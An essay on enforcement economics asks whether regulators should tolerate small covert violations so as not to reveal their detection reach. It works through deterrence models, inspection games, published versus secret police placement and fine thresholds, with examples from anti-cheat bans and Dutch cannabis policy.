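# Can tolerating small violations deter large ones? Enforcement, signalling and covert experimenters

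## What does the argument claim, and what does it assume?

Laws and treaties forbid many things that people can do out of sight, such as making a banned drug, hiding income, falsifying accounts or enriching uranium in an undeclared plant. The enforcer (a tax office, a police force, an inspectorate or another state) sees only some of these violations and has to decide how to respond to them. The usual answer is to act on every violation it has the resources to pursue. A less common argument is that an enforcer worried above all about a rare and very large violation should let small, contained ones pass, because each time it steps in, it shows violators what it can detect and where it acts, and they can use that knowledge to plan something worse.

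The argument involves two parties, a regulator and an experimenter. The regulator is whoever tries to detect and stop violations, and its reach is what it can in fact detect and stop. The experimenter may secretly carry out a forbidden project. It can comply, commit a small violation that does limited harm, or commit a large one that does far more. Because the experimenter is unsure of the regulator's reach, it may find a small violation worth committing partly to learn from the response. I call such a violation a probe. Chen, Du and colleagues model this idea in *Peer Learning, Enforcement, and Reputation*. In their two-period model, firms use their own misconduct to test how inclined a regulator is to enforce, while the regulator tries to build a reputation for strictness.

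### Deterrence as an expected cost

Most economic work on enforcement starts from an essay of 1968 by the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, a reprint of that essay, assumes that a person commits an offence if the expected utility from it exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Write Y for the income from the offence, p for the probability of conviction and f for the punishment, expressed in money. The expected utility of offending is then

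p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y).

For a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average outcome, this comes to Y − pf. If the gain is g, the regulator deters the act when pf is greater than g. Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, trace the framework to Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century and credit Becker with treating the probability of detection as something the state chooses.

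Suppose a large violation is worth 60 to the experimenter and carries a sanction of 200. If the experimenter puts the chance of being caught at 35 per cent, the expected sanction is 70 and the project does not go ahead. At 25 per cent the expected sanction is 50, and it goes ahead. The experimenter's estimate can change the decision even if the regulator's real abilities stay the same.

An offender's estimate of the chance of being caught may matter more than the sanction. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe offenders respond more to a change in the probability of conviction than to a change in the punishment. In his framework, this means that offenders like risk. If they are right, a regulator that offenders came to see as less likely to catch them could not restore deterrence by raising sanctions in proportion.

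Becker also gives a reason for leaving some offences alone, but it differs from the argument for tolerance. He asks "how many offenses should be permitted" and answers by minimising a social loss with three parts: the net damage from offences, the cost of catching and convicting offenders, and the social cost of punishing them. Because the second and third parts rise with enforcement, the best policy normally permits some offences. If stopping a small violation cost nothing, Becker's regulator would stop it, while a regulator worried about revealing the reach of its enforcement might still hold back.

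### The five premises

Written out, the argument has five premises.

1. Experimenters are unsure of the regulator's reach.
2. A visible intervention, meaning one that the violator or others can observe, changes their estimate of that reach.
3. They use the new estimate to attempt larger violations.
4. The harm the regulator tolerates is smaller than the harm it averts.
5. The regulator could not cheaply have deterred the small violations outright.

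The uncertainty in premise 1 exists in most covert settings, and governments protect it. US freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold investigative guidelines where disclosure "could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law", as the Department of Justice's *Exemption 7(E)* guide explains. But the uncertainty may not always be worth keeping. If a regulator deters more by announcing how and where it inspects, it ought to end the uncertainty.

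The problem with Premise 2 is that an intervention most naturally suggests that the regulator is strong. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2025) models a firm that does not know whether its inspector is capable or short of capacity. In one example, the firm thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that the inspector is constrained. A constrained inspector manages an audit in only 10 per cent of periods, while a capable one trying its hardest would manage 70 per cent. The firm therefore expects an audit with probability 0.25. This rises to 0.52 after one audit and falls to 0.16 after one period without an audit. In this example, intervention deters and silence weakens deterrence, which is the reverse of what the case for tolerance requires.

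An intervention can help violators only if it reveals something more specific than strength, such as a place, a method or a threshold. Suppose the large violation worth 60 can go by either of two routes. The regulator can watch only one, where it catches 70 per cent of what passes. The experimenter doesn't know which route the regulator is watching, so puts the risk on each at 35 per cent and doesn't attempt the violation. Then the experimenter sends a small probe down the first route.

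If the regulator stops the probe, the experimenter knows that the second route is open and that the expected cost of a large violation there is zero. If the probe gets through, and the regulator normally stops whatever it sees, the chance that the first route is the watched one falls from 50 to about 23 per cent. The risk of capture on that route falls to about 16 per cent, and the expected cost to about 32. In both cases the large violation is worth committing. But if the regulator lets every small violation pass, and the experimenter knows this, the probe reveals nothing about which route is watched. The estimated risk of capture stays at 35 per cent, and the experimenter does not attempt the large violation. Game theorists call this pooling, meaning that the regulator behaves the same way whatever its true position.

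The example's assumptions are chosen to produce its result. The regulator cannot move its watch to the other route after stopping the probe, and the experimenter remains free and solvent after being caught. The example also assumes that the regulator can keep to its policy even when it sees a violation it could stop, and that the experimenter interprets inaction as policy. An experimenter who thought the regulator had failed to detect the probe would draw the second conclusion above and go ahead. The main theoretical question about premise 2 is therefore when intervening reveals what a regulator can detect. Whether actual violators learn from the enforcement they see is an empirical question that also bears on premise 3.

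Online games provide an everyday version of the worry. Riot Games, which publishes the free-to-play shooter VALORANT, runs anti-cheat software called Vanguard. In *Vanguard x VALORANT*, Chavez, writing as a data engineer on the Vanguard team, explains that the software often detects a cheater at once but the company deliberately waits before banning the account. If bans were instant, a cheat developer could keep altering the program and testing it on new accounts until no ban came. A delay slows each round of testing, so the detection method stays useful for longer. Chavez admits that honest players lose ranked matches to cheaters the company has already detected. Riot planned to restore the rank they lost.

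This is good first-hand evidence that an experienced regulator, which banned 3.6 million accounts for cheating in four years, believes premise 2 and acts on it. It supports only half of premise 3, because the developers use what they learn to keep cheating but the account doesn't describe them moving on to more serious offences. A violator who learns where the regulator looks may continue at the same scale somewhere else. Escalation matters most in covert weapons programmes, and how states respond when they detect one shows how far they believe premises 2 and 3.

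Premise 4 compares the harm that tolerance allows with the harm it prevents. Suppose tolerance allows n small violations, each doing harm h, and lowers the probability of a large violation with harm H by d. Tolerance reduces expected harm if n × h is less than d × H. If H is 1,000 and d is four percentage points, the expected harm averted is 40, so the regulator could tolerate seven small violations of harm 5 and would break even at eight. Here n has to include the violations that tolerance encourages. The regulator will seldom have a good estimate of d, because it can't count large violations that never happened.

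The sign of d is also in doubt. Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou (2022), in *Fraud Power Laws*, model a manager who manipulates earnings under a monitor of uncertain quality. As the monitor keeps failing to detect fraud, the manager thinks less of it and commits larger frauds. Lukyanov reaches a related result: under certain conditions, a long enough run of missed audits leads the firm to violate even when the inspector is capable and working at full effort. A tolerated violator, like an undetected one, sees no response. So premise 4 depends on whether tolerance emboldens violators and whether a failure that starts small will reliably stay small.

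That leaves premise 5. If the regulator can cheaply deter small violations, nobody probes and there is nothing to tolerate. The cost of deterring them depends partly on how detection works. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) point out in their survey article, *law, public enforcement of*, that a single patrol or audit often detects several kinds of offence, as when a roadside police officer notices both littering and speeding. The optimal fine is then the harm divided by the probability of detection. For a harm of 5 and a detection rate of 35 per cent, the fine is about 14, which most offenders could pay.

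But probes are harder to deter than ordinary small offences, because the experimenter gets information of some value v as well as the direct gain g. The expected sanction therefore has to exceed g + v. If v is large because a large violation would be very lucrative, the necessary fine may exceed what the experimenter owns. Premise 5 is therefore more plausible for the people the regulator fears most than for ordinary petty violators.

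### Three arguments under one name

People who say that small violations are better left alone may mean any of three things. The five premises set out the information version, in which the regulator's silence keeps experimenters uncertain about its reach. In the substitution version, leniency towards the lesser offence gives someone who is going to offend anyway a reason to choose it over a greater one. In the learning version, the violation itself is useful, because a small early failure makes those who see it more cautious or halts a project before it grows.

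Dutch policy on cannabis is a clear example of substitution. Selling the drug in a coffee shop is still a criminal offence in the Netherlands, but the Public Prosecution Service does not prosecute coffee shops for it if they meet strict conditions. It also does not prosecute people for possessing up to five grams or five plants. The Government of the Netherlands explains in *Difference between hard and soft drugs* that cannabis users then need not buy from criminal dealers, who might easily bring them into contact with hard drugs. This reasoning does not depend on anyone being uncertain about police capabilities, so the policy might still work even if premises 1 to 3 were all false, as long as the tolerated harm is smaller than the harm averted.

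Economists discuss this effect as marginal deterrence, which means giving a person who will offend anyway a reason to choose the lesser offence. Riot's bans show what happens without it. In *Vanguard hits new ‘Bans-Per-Second’ record*, Koskinas, a second member of the Vanguard team, describes "ragehacking", in which cheaters who realise they will be banned whatever they do cheat as hard as they can in their few remaining games. Discreet and flagrant cheating lead to the same suspension, so these cheaters gain nothing by being discreet. But Polinsky and Shavell warn that steering people away from the worse act may require sanctions for the lesser act so low that they no longer deter it. The central question for the substitution version is whether leniency toward small violations makes large ones less attractive on balance, and the answer bears on premises 4 and 5.

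In the learning version, the regulator only has to stand aside. The people involved learn from a warning shot, an accident or collapse bad enough to frighten them but small enough for everyone to survive. The violation therefore has to fail, because an experimenter whose small project succeeds learns that such projects work and may gain the money and skill for a bigger one. This version depends almost entirely on premise 4, and uncertainty about the regulator's reach is again irrelevant.

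The versions also differ in what the violator has to know. Substitution works only if people are confident that the lesser offence will go unpunished, which is why coffee shops can trade openly. In the information version, the experimenter should know that the regulator sometimes lets things pass, but not whether it did so this time. In the learning version, the experimenter need not think about the regulator at all. Evidence for one version therefore does little to support the others. For example, evidence that coffee shops keep cannabis users away from heroin would not help an arms inspector judge whether silence protects a detection method.

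### Tolerance and its look-alikes

Tolerance here means a policy of leaving detected small violations alone. Several other things can look like tolerance, and the political scientist Alisha Holland developed useful tests for telling them apart in her research on squatting and street vending in Latin American cities. In *Voting for Forbearance*, Holland (2015) defines forbearance as intentional and revocable leniency toward violations of the law. She checks whether the government is able to enforce the law, whether its leniency is intentional, and whether it can revoke that leniency.

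Tolerance requires the capacity to enforce, which an agency lacks if it doesn't detect violations or has no staff or budget to act on them. Tolerance must also be revocable, unlike legalisation or amnesty, in which the state formally gives up its right to enforce. Holland's example is President Obama's decision in 2012 to suspend the deportation of young people who had come to the United States illegally as children. The next president could reverse the order, so those it covered remained legally insecure. Long neglect isn't tolerance either, because a state that has stopped watching an area cannot easily resume enforcement. A tolerant regulator has to keep collecting information and keep its procedures ready, so tolerance in this sense still costs a fair amount.

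Outsiders find these distinctions hard to draw. Holland (2016), in *Forbearance*, develops methods for separating politicians who are unable to enforce from those who are unwilling, but a scholar has records and statistics to work with, and an experimenter has much less. The information version relies on this confusion to hide what the regulator can do, but the confusion can also lead an experimenter to mistake restraint for weakness.

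When people recognise tolerance, they can take it as a signal of whose interests the enforcer serves. In Holland's survey experiment in Bogotá, 60 per cent of poor voters thought that a candidate who promised not to enforce the law served their interests, against 25 per cent for a candidate who planned to enforce it. Politicians forbear partly so that voters will notice. A regulator that wants to hide its reach may attract the same attention without wanting it.

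A warning is a visible intervention, though it can pass for tolerance because it is gentler than a fine. In the example with two routes, a letter about the probe would reveal the watched route as surely as a prison sentence would. Riot also uses such measures. Chavez describes "restrictions" that require suspicious players, and some detected cheaters, to turn on Windows security features. The player keeps the account but learns that Riot has noticed something.

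Delayed punishment is the closest alternative to tolerance, and the one most likely to make it unnecessary. Riot does not let detected cheaters off. Koskinas describes monthly waves of bans and slowing cheat developers down by "obfuscating and delaying our response", yet in 2024 the median cheater completed only six games before the ban. A delay like that gives a regulator much of the secrecy that tolerance is meant to provide in the information version of the argument, while still punishing the violator. Riot can accept the delay because the harm done in the meantime is small and Riot can largely undo it.

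Delaying punishment does not protect a detection method if punishing at any time would expose it. Wired (2017) reported that in March 2017 the US Department of Justice asked a federal court to dismiss an indictment in a child-pornography case to keep an investigative technique secret. The FBI had gathered some of the evidence by exploiting a vulnerability in the anonymity network Tor, and the defence was entitled to ask how. The offence was grave, so this was not tolerance of a small violation, but the prosecutors made the same trade-off by giving up a current case to protect a method they hoped to use again.

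## Should a regulator announce how and where it inspects?

The American prosecutors who gave up a case to protect an investigative technique were keeping a method secret. A regulator can also publish or withhold more ordinary facts: how often it inspects, which places it watches on which days, and how far past a legal limit someone can go before it acts. The right choice isn't the same for all of them. A regulator that inspects often enough does better when everyone knows the odds of an inspection, but it often does worse if it reveals where its inspectors are.

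### The inspection game

In the basic inspection game, an experimenter decides whether to comply or violate and a regulator decides whether to inspect, and neither sees the other's choice first. The experimenter gains 1 from an uninspected violation and loses 4 if caught. The regulator loses 1 if it inspects and 5 if it misses a violation. For simplicity, an inspection always finds a violation and stops it before it does harm.

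| | Experimenter complies | Experimenter violates |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator inspects | Regulator −1, experimenter 0 | Regulator −1, experimenter −4 |
| Regulator does not inspect | Regulator 0, experimenter 0 | Regulator −5, experimenter +1 |

No fixed pair of choices is stable here. If the regulator never inspected, the experimenter would always violate, so the regulator would start inspecting. The experimenter would then comply, and the regulator would stop inspecting to save money. In the only equilibrium, both sides act at random, each with odds that leave the other indifferent between its two choices.

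If the regulator inspects with probability p, the experimenter gains (1 − p) × 1 − p × 4 = 1 − 5p on average from a violation, which is zero when p is 0.2. If the experimenter violates with probability q, the regulator loses 5q on average by not inspecting and 1 by inspecting, so it is indifferent when q is also 0.2. At these probabilities, the regulator's expected loss is 1 per period. Inspections account for 0.2 of this, and missed violations, which happen in 16 per cent of periods, account for 0.8.

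Tougher sanctions don't help much in this game. Suppose the experimenter loses 9 instead of 4 when caught. The regulator then needs to inspect only 10 per cent of the time, but the experimenter still violates 20 per cent of the time, because the violation rate depends on the regulator's costs, which haven't changed. In Becker's framework, a higher sanction deters more people because the state commits to a probability of conviction.

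### Publishing the odds

Suppose the regulator moves first and announces that it will inspect 21 per cent of the time, and the experimenter believes it. A violation is now worth 0.79 − 0.84, or −0.05, so the experimenter complies. The regulator's loss falls from 1 to 0.21 per period, all of it from inspections, even though it inspects only one percentage point more often than before. The experimenter is no worse off, since its expected payoff in the original game was also zero.

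Game theorists call this inspector leadership. Von Stengel (2016), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, proves the general result for two-player games in which, as here, one side would always want to switch its choice given the other's. The regulator's best commitment is the inspection rate it would have used without announcing it, or one slightly higher, and the whole benefit comes from the change in the other side's behaviour.

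The regulator's main difficulty is making its announcement credible. Once the experimenter complies, inspections find no violations, and the regulator could save 1 by skipping the next inspection. If the experimenter expects it to skip, both sides are back where they were before the announcement. Von Stengel proposes a "roulette wheel", a randomising device with odds that outsiders can check, to decide in each period whether an inspection takes place. In practice, an inspection quota written into law might have some of the same effect, while a press release about the regulator's intentions would do little.

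These games came out of arms control. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, written for the RAND Corporation, considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of items from a weapons production line, or of seismic events under a nuclear test ban. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, let the inspector lead by announcing its odds of inspecting in advance. He gave only the inspector this privilege because the inspected party has already promised to comply and so can't openly threaten to break its word. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in the handbook survey *Inspection games*, recount how the subject then spread to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. The textbook chapter *Inspector Leadership* (1996) adds that inspected parties comply in the vast majority of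 cases, which looks more like the game with an announcement than the one without one, in which they violate a fifth of the time.

If the number of inspections is fixed, as in Dresher's model, an experimenter who sees each visit can violate safely once none are left. Suppose there are two periods and one inspection, and the experimenter gains 1 from a successful violation and loses 1 if caught. The inspector's best plan is to visit in the first period with probability one-third and otherwise save the visit for the second. The experimenter's expected gain is then one-third, whether it violates at once or waits to see whether the inspector uses up the visit.

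Even with an announced schedule, the experimenter in von Stengel's model complies while any inspections remain and violates at every opportunity once they have run out. As one extension, von Stengel suggests that a treaty could fix the overall frequency of inspections instead of their number, using a public randomising device. The experimenter would then face the same risk of inspection after a visit as before it.

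The regulator here publishes only the probability of inspection. If it also published the dates, the experimenter would comply on those days and violate on all the others. With inspections on one day in five, the regulator would then lose 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 4.2 per period, about twenty times its loss when it publishes only the probability.

Publishing even the odds of inspection helps a regulator only if those odds are high enough to deter violations. If a regulator could inspect only 15 per cent of the time and said so, experimenters would know that a violation was worth 0.85 − 0.60, or 0.25, to them. If it said nothing, and experimenters thought it equally likely to be inspecting 15 or 35 per cent of the time, they would put the risk at 25 per cent and comply. So the uncertainty in premise 1 of the argument for tolerance mainly helps a regulator that inspects too rarely to deter violations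 if its rate is known.

Covert projects leave more regulators unable to inspect often enough to deter violations. If an inspection finds a hidden violation only half the time, the regulator has to inspect 40 per cent of the time instead of 20 to get the same deterrence, and it may not have the staff for that.

### Publishing the places

The economist Edward Lazear finds that whether a city should tell drivers where its police are depends on how many police it has (*Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, 2004, later published as *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*). Suppose a city has Z miles of road and G officers, each of whom can watch one mile. Speeding is worth V per mile to a driver, and the fine is K. If the officers' positions are secret, the expected fine on any mile is K × G/Z. Drivers speed everywhere if the expected fine is less than V and nowhere if it is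 more. If the positions are public, drivers obey the law on the G watched miles and speed on the rest.

Suppose a road is 100 miles long, speeding gains a driver 10 per mile, the fine is 50 and each officer covers one mile. With 20 officers in secret positions, the expected fine per mile equals the gain. With 30, the expected fine is 15 and nobody speeds, but publishing their positions would let drivers speed on the other 70 miles. With 10, the expected fine is 5 and everyone speeds on the whole road, but publishing would stop speeding on 10 miles.

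A city with 21 officers loses 79 miles of good behaviour if it wrongly publishes their positions, while a city with 19 officers loses only 19 miles if it wrongly keeps them secret. A regulator that doesn't know which side of the tipping point it is on should therefore lean towards secrecy.

In Lazear's more general model, the city can do better than either option by announcing a zone and hiding the officers inside it. With 10 officers spread at random over an announced 49 miles, the expected fine in the zone is about 10.2, just enough to stop speeding on all 49 miles instead of 10. Lazear's example is the California Highway Patrol, which announced on television before the July 4 weekend of 2004 that it would be looking for drunk drivers along the 250 miles of Interstate 80 between San Francisco and the Nevada line. Drivers did not know where on that stretch the officers would be.

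*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) reaches a similar result for groups of people. Suppose that half of 100 citizens would never commit a crime, and the other half would commit one unless they were certain of getting caught. The police can check 50 people and can't tell the two halves apart. If they check at random, everyone faces a 50 per cent risk, which deters nobody, and the crime rate is one-half. Now suppose that half of each type have brown eyes, and the police announce that they will check every brown-eyed person and nobody else. No brown-eyed person offends, and the crime rate falls to one-quarter.

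Eye colour has nothing to do with crime in this example. The crackdown works because half-strength policing was wasted on people whom only the certainty of being caught would deter. The three economists show that the best policy never needs more than two levels of policing, and sometimes needs only one. According to *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (2005), an earlier version of the article, the police should treat everyone alike if each extra bit of policing deters fewer people than the last, or if they have so few or so many officers that concentrating them gains nothing.

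In the model of Eeckhout and colleagues, a crackdown is worth doing even though drivers know exactly when the police are there and when they aren't. Criminologists have often thought of a crackdown as a bluff, in which a show of force leaves people overestimating the risk after the police have gone. The criminologist Lawrence Sherman recommended loud crackdowns followed by secret "backdowns". The bluff may not last long on the roads. A review by NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, cites a San Francisco programme in which speeds began to climb within a week of the last enforcement on a street, and the effect was undetectable by the following month.

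They tested the idea on announced speed checks in the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders between 2000 and 2003, using data on 6.5 million cars and 206,146 tickets. Police there planned the announcements at least a month ahead and rotated them fairly mechanically among roads, so the announced stretches weren't simply the ones with the worst drivers. The economists compared speeding under announced and unannounced checks to estimate how much an extra unit of policing deters. They concluded that the value of the lives it would save was close to its cost. The result supports the level of policing in Flanders and shows that a real police force can run a policy like the model's, although nobody there was hiding a large project.

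An arbitrary crackdown is also unfair, because the police put the whole burden of checks on half the population regardless of what those people have done. Eeckhout and colleagues place the idea of such crackdowns alongside earlier research on racial profiling. Rotating checks among roads, as in Flanders, is much easier to defend because everyone takes a turn.

Both models assume that offenders don't respond to policing by moving their violations elsewhere. In Lazear's model, the value of speeding on one mile doesn't depend on what happens on the others, so a driver who slows down for the police doesn't speed more elsewhere to make up for it. Eeckhout and colleagues state that offenders must not be able to switch easily between the policed and unpoliced groups. Covert experimenters are likely to break this assumption, because someone with one forbidden project can usually move it to where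 there is no policing.

In the earlier example with two routes, keeping the watched route secret made the expected sanction 70 on either one, enough to deter a large violation worth 60 but not one worth 80. For the larger violation, under Lazear's rule for thinly spread police, the regulator would publish the watched route, where the expected sanction would double to 140. But the experimenter needs only one route and would take the other, so publishing would deter nothing and the regulator would lose its 35 per cent chance of catching the project.

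When police are few, Lazear's gain from publishing where they will be comes from the miles where drivers now obey the law instead of speeding and paying a fine. This is a real gain if a speeding driver does harm whether or not the police stop the car. But if catching a violation prevents the harm, as when inspectors seize material before anyone can use it, the regulator gains little by deterring violations it would have caught anyway. So the case for publishing inspection sites is strongest for offences like speeding, which people commit wherever they happen to be and which the police can't undo, and weak for a hidden laboratory.

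### Publishing the limits

A tolerant regulator also has to decide whether to tell people how much it tolerates, because those who know the limit can commit violations right up to it.

Suppose a fine jumps by €200 once a driver is more than 20 km/h over the speed limit, and the chance of meeting a camera is 1 in 100. Crossing that threshold then raises the expected fine by €2. If driving d km/h slower than one would like is a nuisance worth 2 × d² cents, slowing by 10 km/h is also a €2 nuisance. Everyone who would like to drive up to 10 km/h above the threshold therefore slows to just below it. A chart of speeds should show a spike below the threshold and a gap above it. Economists call this bunching and use the size of the spike to measure how strongly people respond to the fine.

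The spike doesn't always appear. Finland has the same kind of line for speeding. A driver 7 to 20 km/h over the limit pays a fixed fine of €140 to €200, and above that the fine depends on income and has no ceiling. In 2019 the police fined the ice hockey player Rasmus Ristolainen about €120,000. Kaila (2026), in *How Do People React to Income-Based Fines?*, matched Finnish speed-camera tickets to tax records and found no crowding below the line, even among the best-paid quarter of drivers, whose fines jumped by around €500 at the line.

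These drivers may have known about the jump and decided that avoiding it wasn't worth the bother, or they may not have understood the rule. Kaila separates the two explanations by looking at whether drivers reoffended. A driver who already knew the size of the fine would have no reason to change after paying it. But drivers who landed just above the line, and so paid about €200 more on average, were about 15 per cent less likely to reoffend over the next six months, which suggests they hadn't understood the rule. Kaila contrasts Finland with Germany, where Traxler and colleagues found that drivers clearly cluster below the speeds at which fines step up. The German schedule is stable and the same for every driver, so people can learn it.

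People therefore cluster near a limit only if they understand it. Most motorists have little reason to study a fine schedule, but someone planning a large covert project has strong reason to learn what the regulator will overlook, so the German result is probably the better guide to how experimenters would treat a published threshold for tolerance. If the regulator promises to ignore everything below a certain size, experimenters who would have stopped well short of it also have a reason to move closer to it, because doing so no longer carries any risk.

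One response is to make the limit random. In *Speed limits*, Jelnov and Klunover (2021) study a regulator that can catch every violator at no cost but can impose only one fixed fine. It doesn't know how much each person enjoys the activity. If it sets the limit too low, the people who enjoy it most will pay the fine and go as far as they can. If it sets the limit high enough for them to obey, everyone else will go up to the limit too.

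In this example, an activity's level, x, runs from 0 to 100, and the harm it does equals x. Two-thirds of people get a benefit of 10√x from the activity, and the other third get 20√x. The fine is 80. People who are indifferent between two levels choose the lower one.

- With a fixed limit of 4, ordinary people stop at 4, because going all the way to 100 and paying the fine would leave them no better off. The keen third go to 100. Average harm is 36.
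- With a fixed limit of 36, the keen third are just willing to stop there, and ordinary people go up to 36 as well. Average harm is again 36, and no other fixed limit does better.
- Now the regulator announces that it will toss a coin, after people have acted, to set the limit at 16 or 64. Ordinary people stop at 16. The keen third go to 64, accepting an even chance of the fine. Average harm falls to 32.

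Here the regulator publishes the odds and hides the outcome, as in inspector leadership. Jelnov and Klunover prove that a random limit of this kind beats any fixed one when enough people are of the less keen type, the activity can go high enough, and its benefits eventually level off. The theorem doesn't depend on their worked example, which is unreliable. The example puts the limit that would hold the keener type at 70, but their formula gives about 58, and a fixed limit of 58 would beat their random limit.

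A random limit may not help against large violations. In the example above, it lowers average harm because ordinary people do less, but the keenest do more, 64 instead of 36. If harm grew with the square of the activity, average harm would be 1,296 under the fixed limit of 36 and 1,536 under the coin toss. A regulator mainly worried about rare, very large violations should be wary of a policy that works by letting the most determined people do more.

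The regulator could also get the same result without secrecy by charging a fine of 40 above a level of 16 and 80 above 64. Jelnov and Klunover accept this but defend the lottery on practical grounds, because changing a schedule of fines may take new legislation, while deciding when to collect an existing fine does not.

Lemos and Stein (2010) suggest an enforcement limit that shifts with violators' behaviour. How fast a driver can go without being penalised depends on how fast other drivers are going, so when some slow down, the rest have to slow down too. Lemos and Stein call this "cascaded retreat". It gives violators no fixed limit to stay just below, but it requires them to see one another, which people running secret projects generally can't do.

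Another approach is to publish a limit and quietly enforce a looser one. Gilbert's *Insincere Rules* (2015) describes a legislature that wants people to drive at 55 miles per hour and posts a limit of 45. This works partly by making the penalties steeper, since a driver doing 56 is now 11 over the limit instead of 1. It also works by deception, which fails once people work out what the rule-maker really wants. In Gilbert's example, parents who want their children in bed by 8:00 set a bedtime of 7:30 but get angry only at 8:30. Children who believe in the 7:30 bedtime are in bed by 8:00, but those who have worked out what their parents want stay up until 8:30. A hidden margin of tolerance has the same problem, because each violation that draws no response helps people work out the real limit.

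Uncertain limits also affect people who mean to obey the law. Gilbert notes that uncertainty can cause too much compliance as well as too little. Both can happen under the same vague rule. Suppose the sanction is 40. If a lawful act close to the legal limit has a 10 per cent chance of being mistaken for a violation, its expected penalty is 4, and anyone to whom it is worth only 3 will give it up. If an act just over the limit has a 60 per cent chance of being punished, its expected penalty is 24. Someone to whom it is worth 30 will go ahead, though a clear rule enforced every time would have deterred them.

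Vague laws also raise a problem of fair notice, because people can't reasonably plan around a law whose content they have to guess. Montana once replaced its numerical speed limit on interstate highways with a duty to drive at "reasonable and prudent" speeds. Gilbert observes that drivers under such a rule may not know how fast they can go.

This is a serious objection to hiding what the law forbids, but a much weaker one to hiding where the police are, because a driver who keeps to a posted limit doesn't need to know which bridge has the camera. A secret margin above a clear published limit falls somewhere between. People who obey the published limit are never fined, so they have fair notice. But two people who break it in the same way can be treated differently, and the one who is fined can reasonably ask for an explanation.

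### Who checks a secretive regulator?

A regulator may prefer secrecy because it benefits from it, even when publishing would reduce violations. Lazear's tax example illustrates this. With the same numbers as for the police, a tax return has 100 items, with tax of 10 due on each. The tax office has enough auditors to check 10 items, and it charges 50 for each item on which it catches someone cheating. If it keeps the audited items secret, people cheat on all 100 and it collects 500 in charges. If it publishes the list, people pay honestly on those 10 items and it collects 100. Publishing reduces cheating, but secrecy brings in five times as much money. A tax office that politicians judge by its revenue will therefore want to keep the list secret, and can sincerely say that publishing it would help cheats.

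Organisations that use algorithms to decide such things as who gets a loan or a job often refuse to explain their systems on the ground that applicants would game them. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, treat these organisations as agents of the public that may have interests of their own, and argue that the refusal can hide bias, inefficiency or lack of effort. Their opening example is a tool that Amazon developed to screen job applications, which systematically disadvantaged women.

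They accept some secrecy. Disclosure can come in stages, cover only part of a system or go only to certain audiences. They would begin with how often a system goes wrong, in which direction and for which groups. If the errors fall much more heavily on one group, or run mostly one way, the law should require the organisation to disclose more unless it can justify itself. They believe these partial forms of disclosure leave much less room for legitimate secrecy than people usually assume.

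The argument also applies well to a regulator that tolerates small violations. From outside, a regulator that ignores violations to protect its methods looks the same as one that is lazy, short of staff or friendly with the violators. If it also keeps the policy secret, nobody can tell it that the policy is failing, and it can explain every violation it ignored as part of the plan.

Cofone and Strandburg start from the claim that organisations can publish error patterns without helping anyone to game the system, which is less plausible for a regulator trying to deter covert projects than for a lender. Knowing that a lender wrongly rejects 8 per cent of good applicants doesn't tell a bad applicant how to get through. A covert experimenter, however, could use the share of violations a regulator misses to judge whether breaking the rules is worth the risk. In the inspection game, publishing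 a detection rate of 15 per cent would lead experimenters who had been complying to violate the rules. The regulator often doesn't know the figure anyway, because it can't count the violations it never found.

So the choice of audience matters more for a regulator than for a lender. A court, an auditor or a legislative committee sitting in private could see which violations the regulator detected and left alone, its stated reason each time, and whether the same firms or groups kept benefiting. The experimenters don't have to learn any of this. The need to deter violators therefore doesn't justify a regulator's refusal to show its record of tolerance to such a body.

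## When does intervening give away what a regulator can detect?

Experimenters can't see which violations a regulator has noticed and chosen to tolerate. An experimenter that gets no response to a small violation has to guess whether the regulator missed it or tolerated it, and that guess depends on how the experimenter thinks a regulator would have responded if it had noticed.

### A regulator of unknown reach

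Suppose an experimenter can try a small project, see whether the regulator stops it, and then decide whether to try a large one. The experimenter gains 2 if a small project succeeds and loses 1 if the regulator stops it. With a large project, it gains 6 or loses 10. A successful small project harms the public by 1, and a successful large one by 100. The regulator's reach is either long or short, and the experimenter initially thinks these are equally likely.

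| | Long reach | Short reach |
|---|---|---|
| Small projects the regulator detects | all | none |
| Large projects the regulator stops | 90 per cent | 30 per cent |

If the experimenter puts the chance of being stopped at s, a large project is worth 6(1 − s) − 10s = 6 − 16s, which is negative when s is above 0.375. If b is the probability the experimenter assigns to the regulator having long reach, then s = 0.9b + 0.3(1 − b) = 0.3 + 0.6b, so the regulator deters large projects while b is above 0.125. At the start b is 0.5, so s is 0.6 and a large project is worth −3.6, and without more information the experimenter won't attempt one.

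Now suppose that a long-reach regulator always stops small projects, and the experimenter knows this. If the experimenter tries a small project and the regulator has long reach, the experimenter loses 1 and gives up. If the regulator has short reach, it doesn't intervene, so the experimenter gains 2 and learns that the reach is short. A large project is then worth 6 × 0.7 − 10 × 0.3 = 1.2 to the experimenter. Trying a small project first is worth 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × (2 + 1.2) = 1.1 on average, so the experimenter does it. The expected harm is 0 with long reach and 1 + 0.7 × 100 = 71 with short reach, or 35.5 on average.

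If the regulator has instead committed to letting every small project pass, and the experimenter knows this, the result is pooling. The belief stays at 0.5, the experimenter avoids large projects, and the harm is 1.

| Policy towards small projects | Harm with long reach | Harm with short reach | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop all it detects | 0 | 71 | 35.5 |
| Tolerate all, and experimenters know | 1 | 1 | 1 |
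| Tolerate all, but experimenters expect it to intervene | 11 | 71 | 41 |

The last row shows the worst result, which occurs when a regulator secretly tolerates small projects. Experimenters take its inaction as a sign of short reach, so they try large projects, and one in ten of those gets past even the long-reach regulator.

Intervening never helps the experimenter directly in this example. When the regulator stops a small project, it shows its strength and the experimenter gives up. The harm comes from the habit of intervening, because the experimenter can then infer from inaction that the regulator's reach is short. In the earlier example with two routes, stopping the probe was itself the mistake, because the experimenter learned from it to take the other route.

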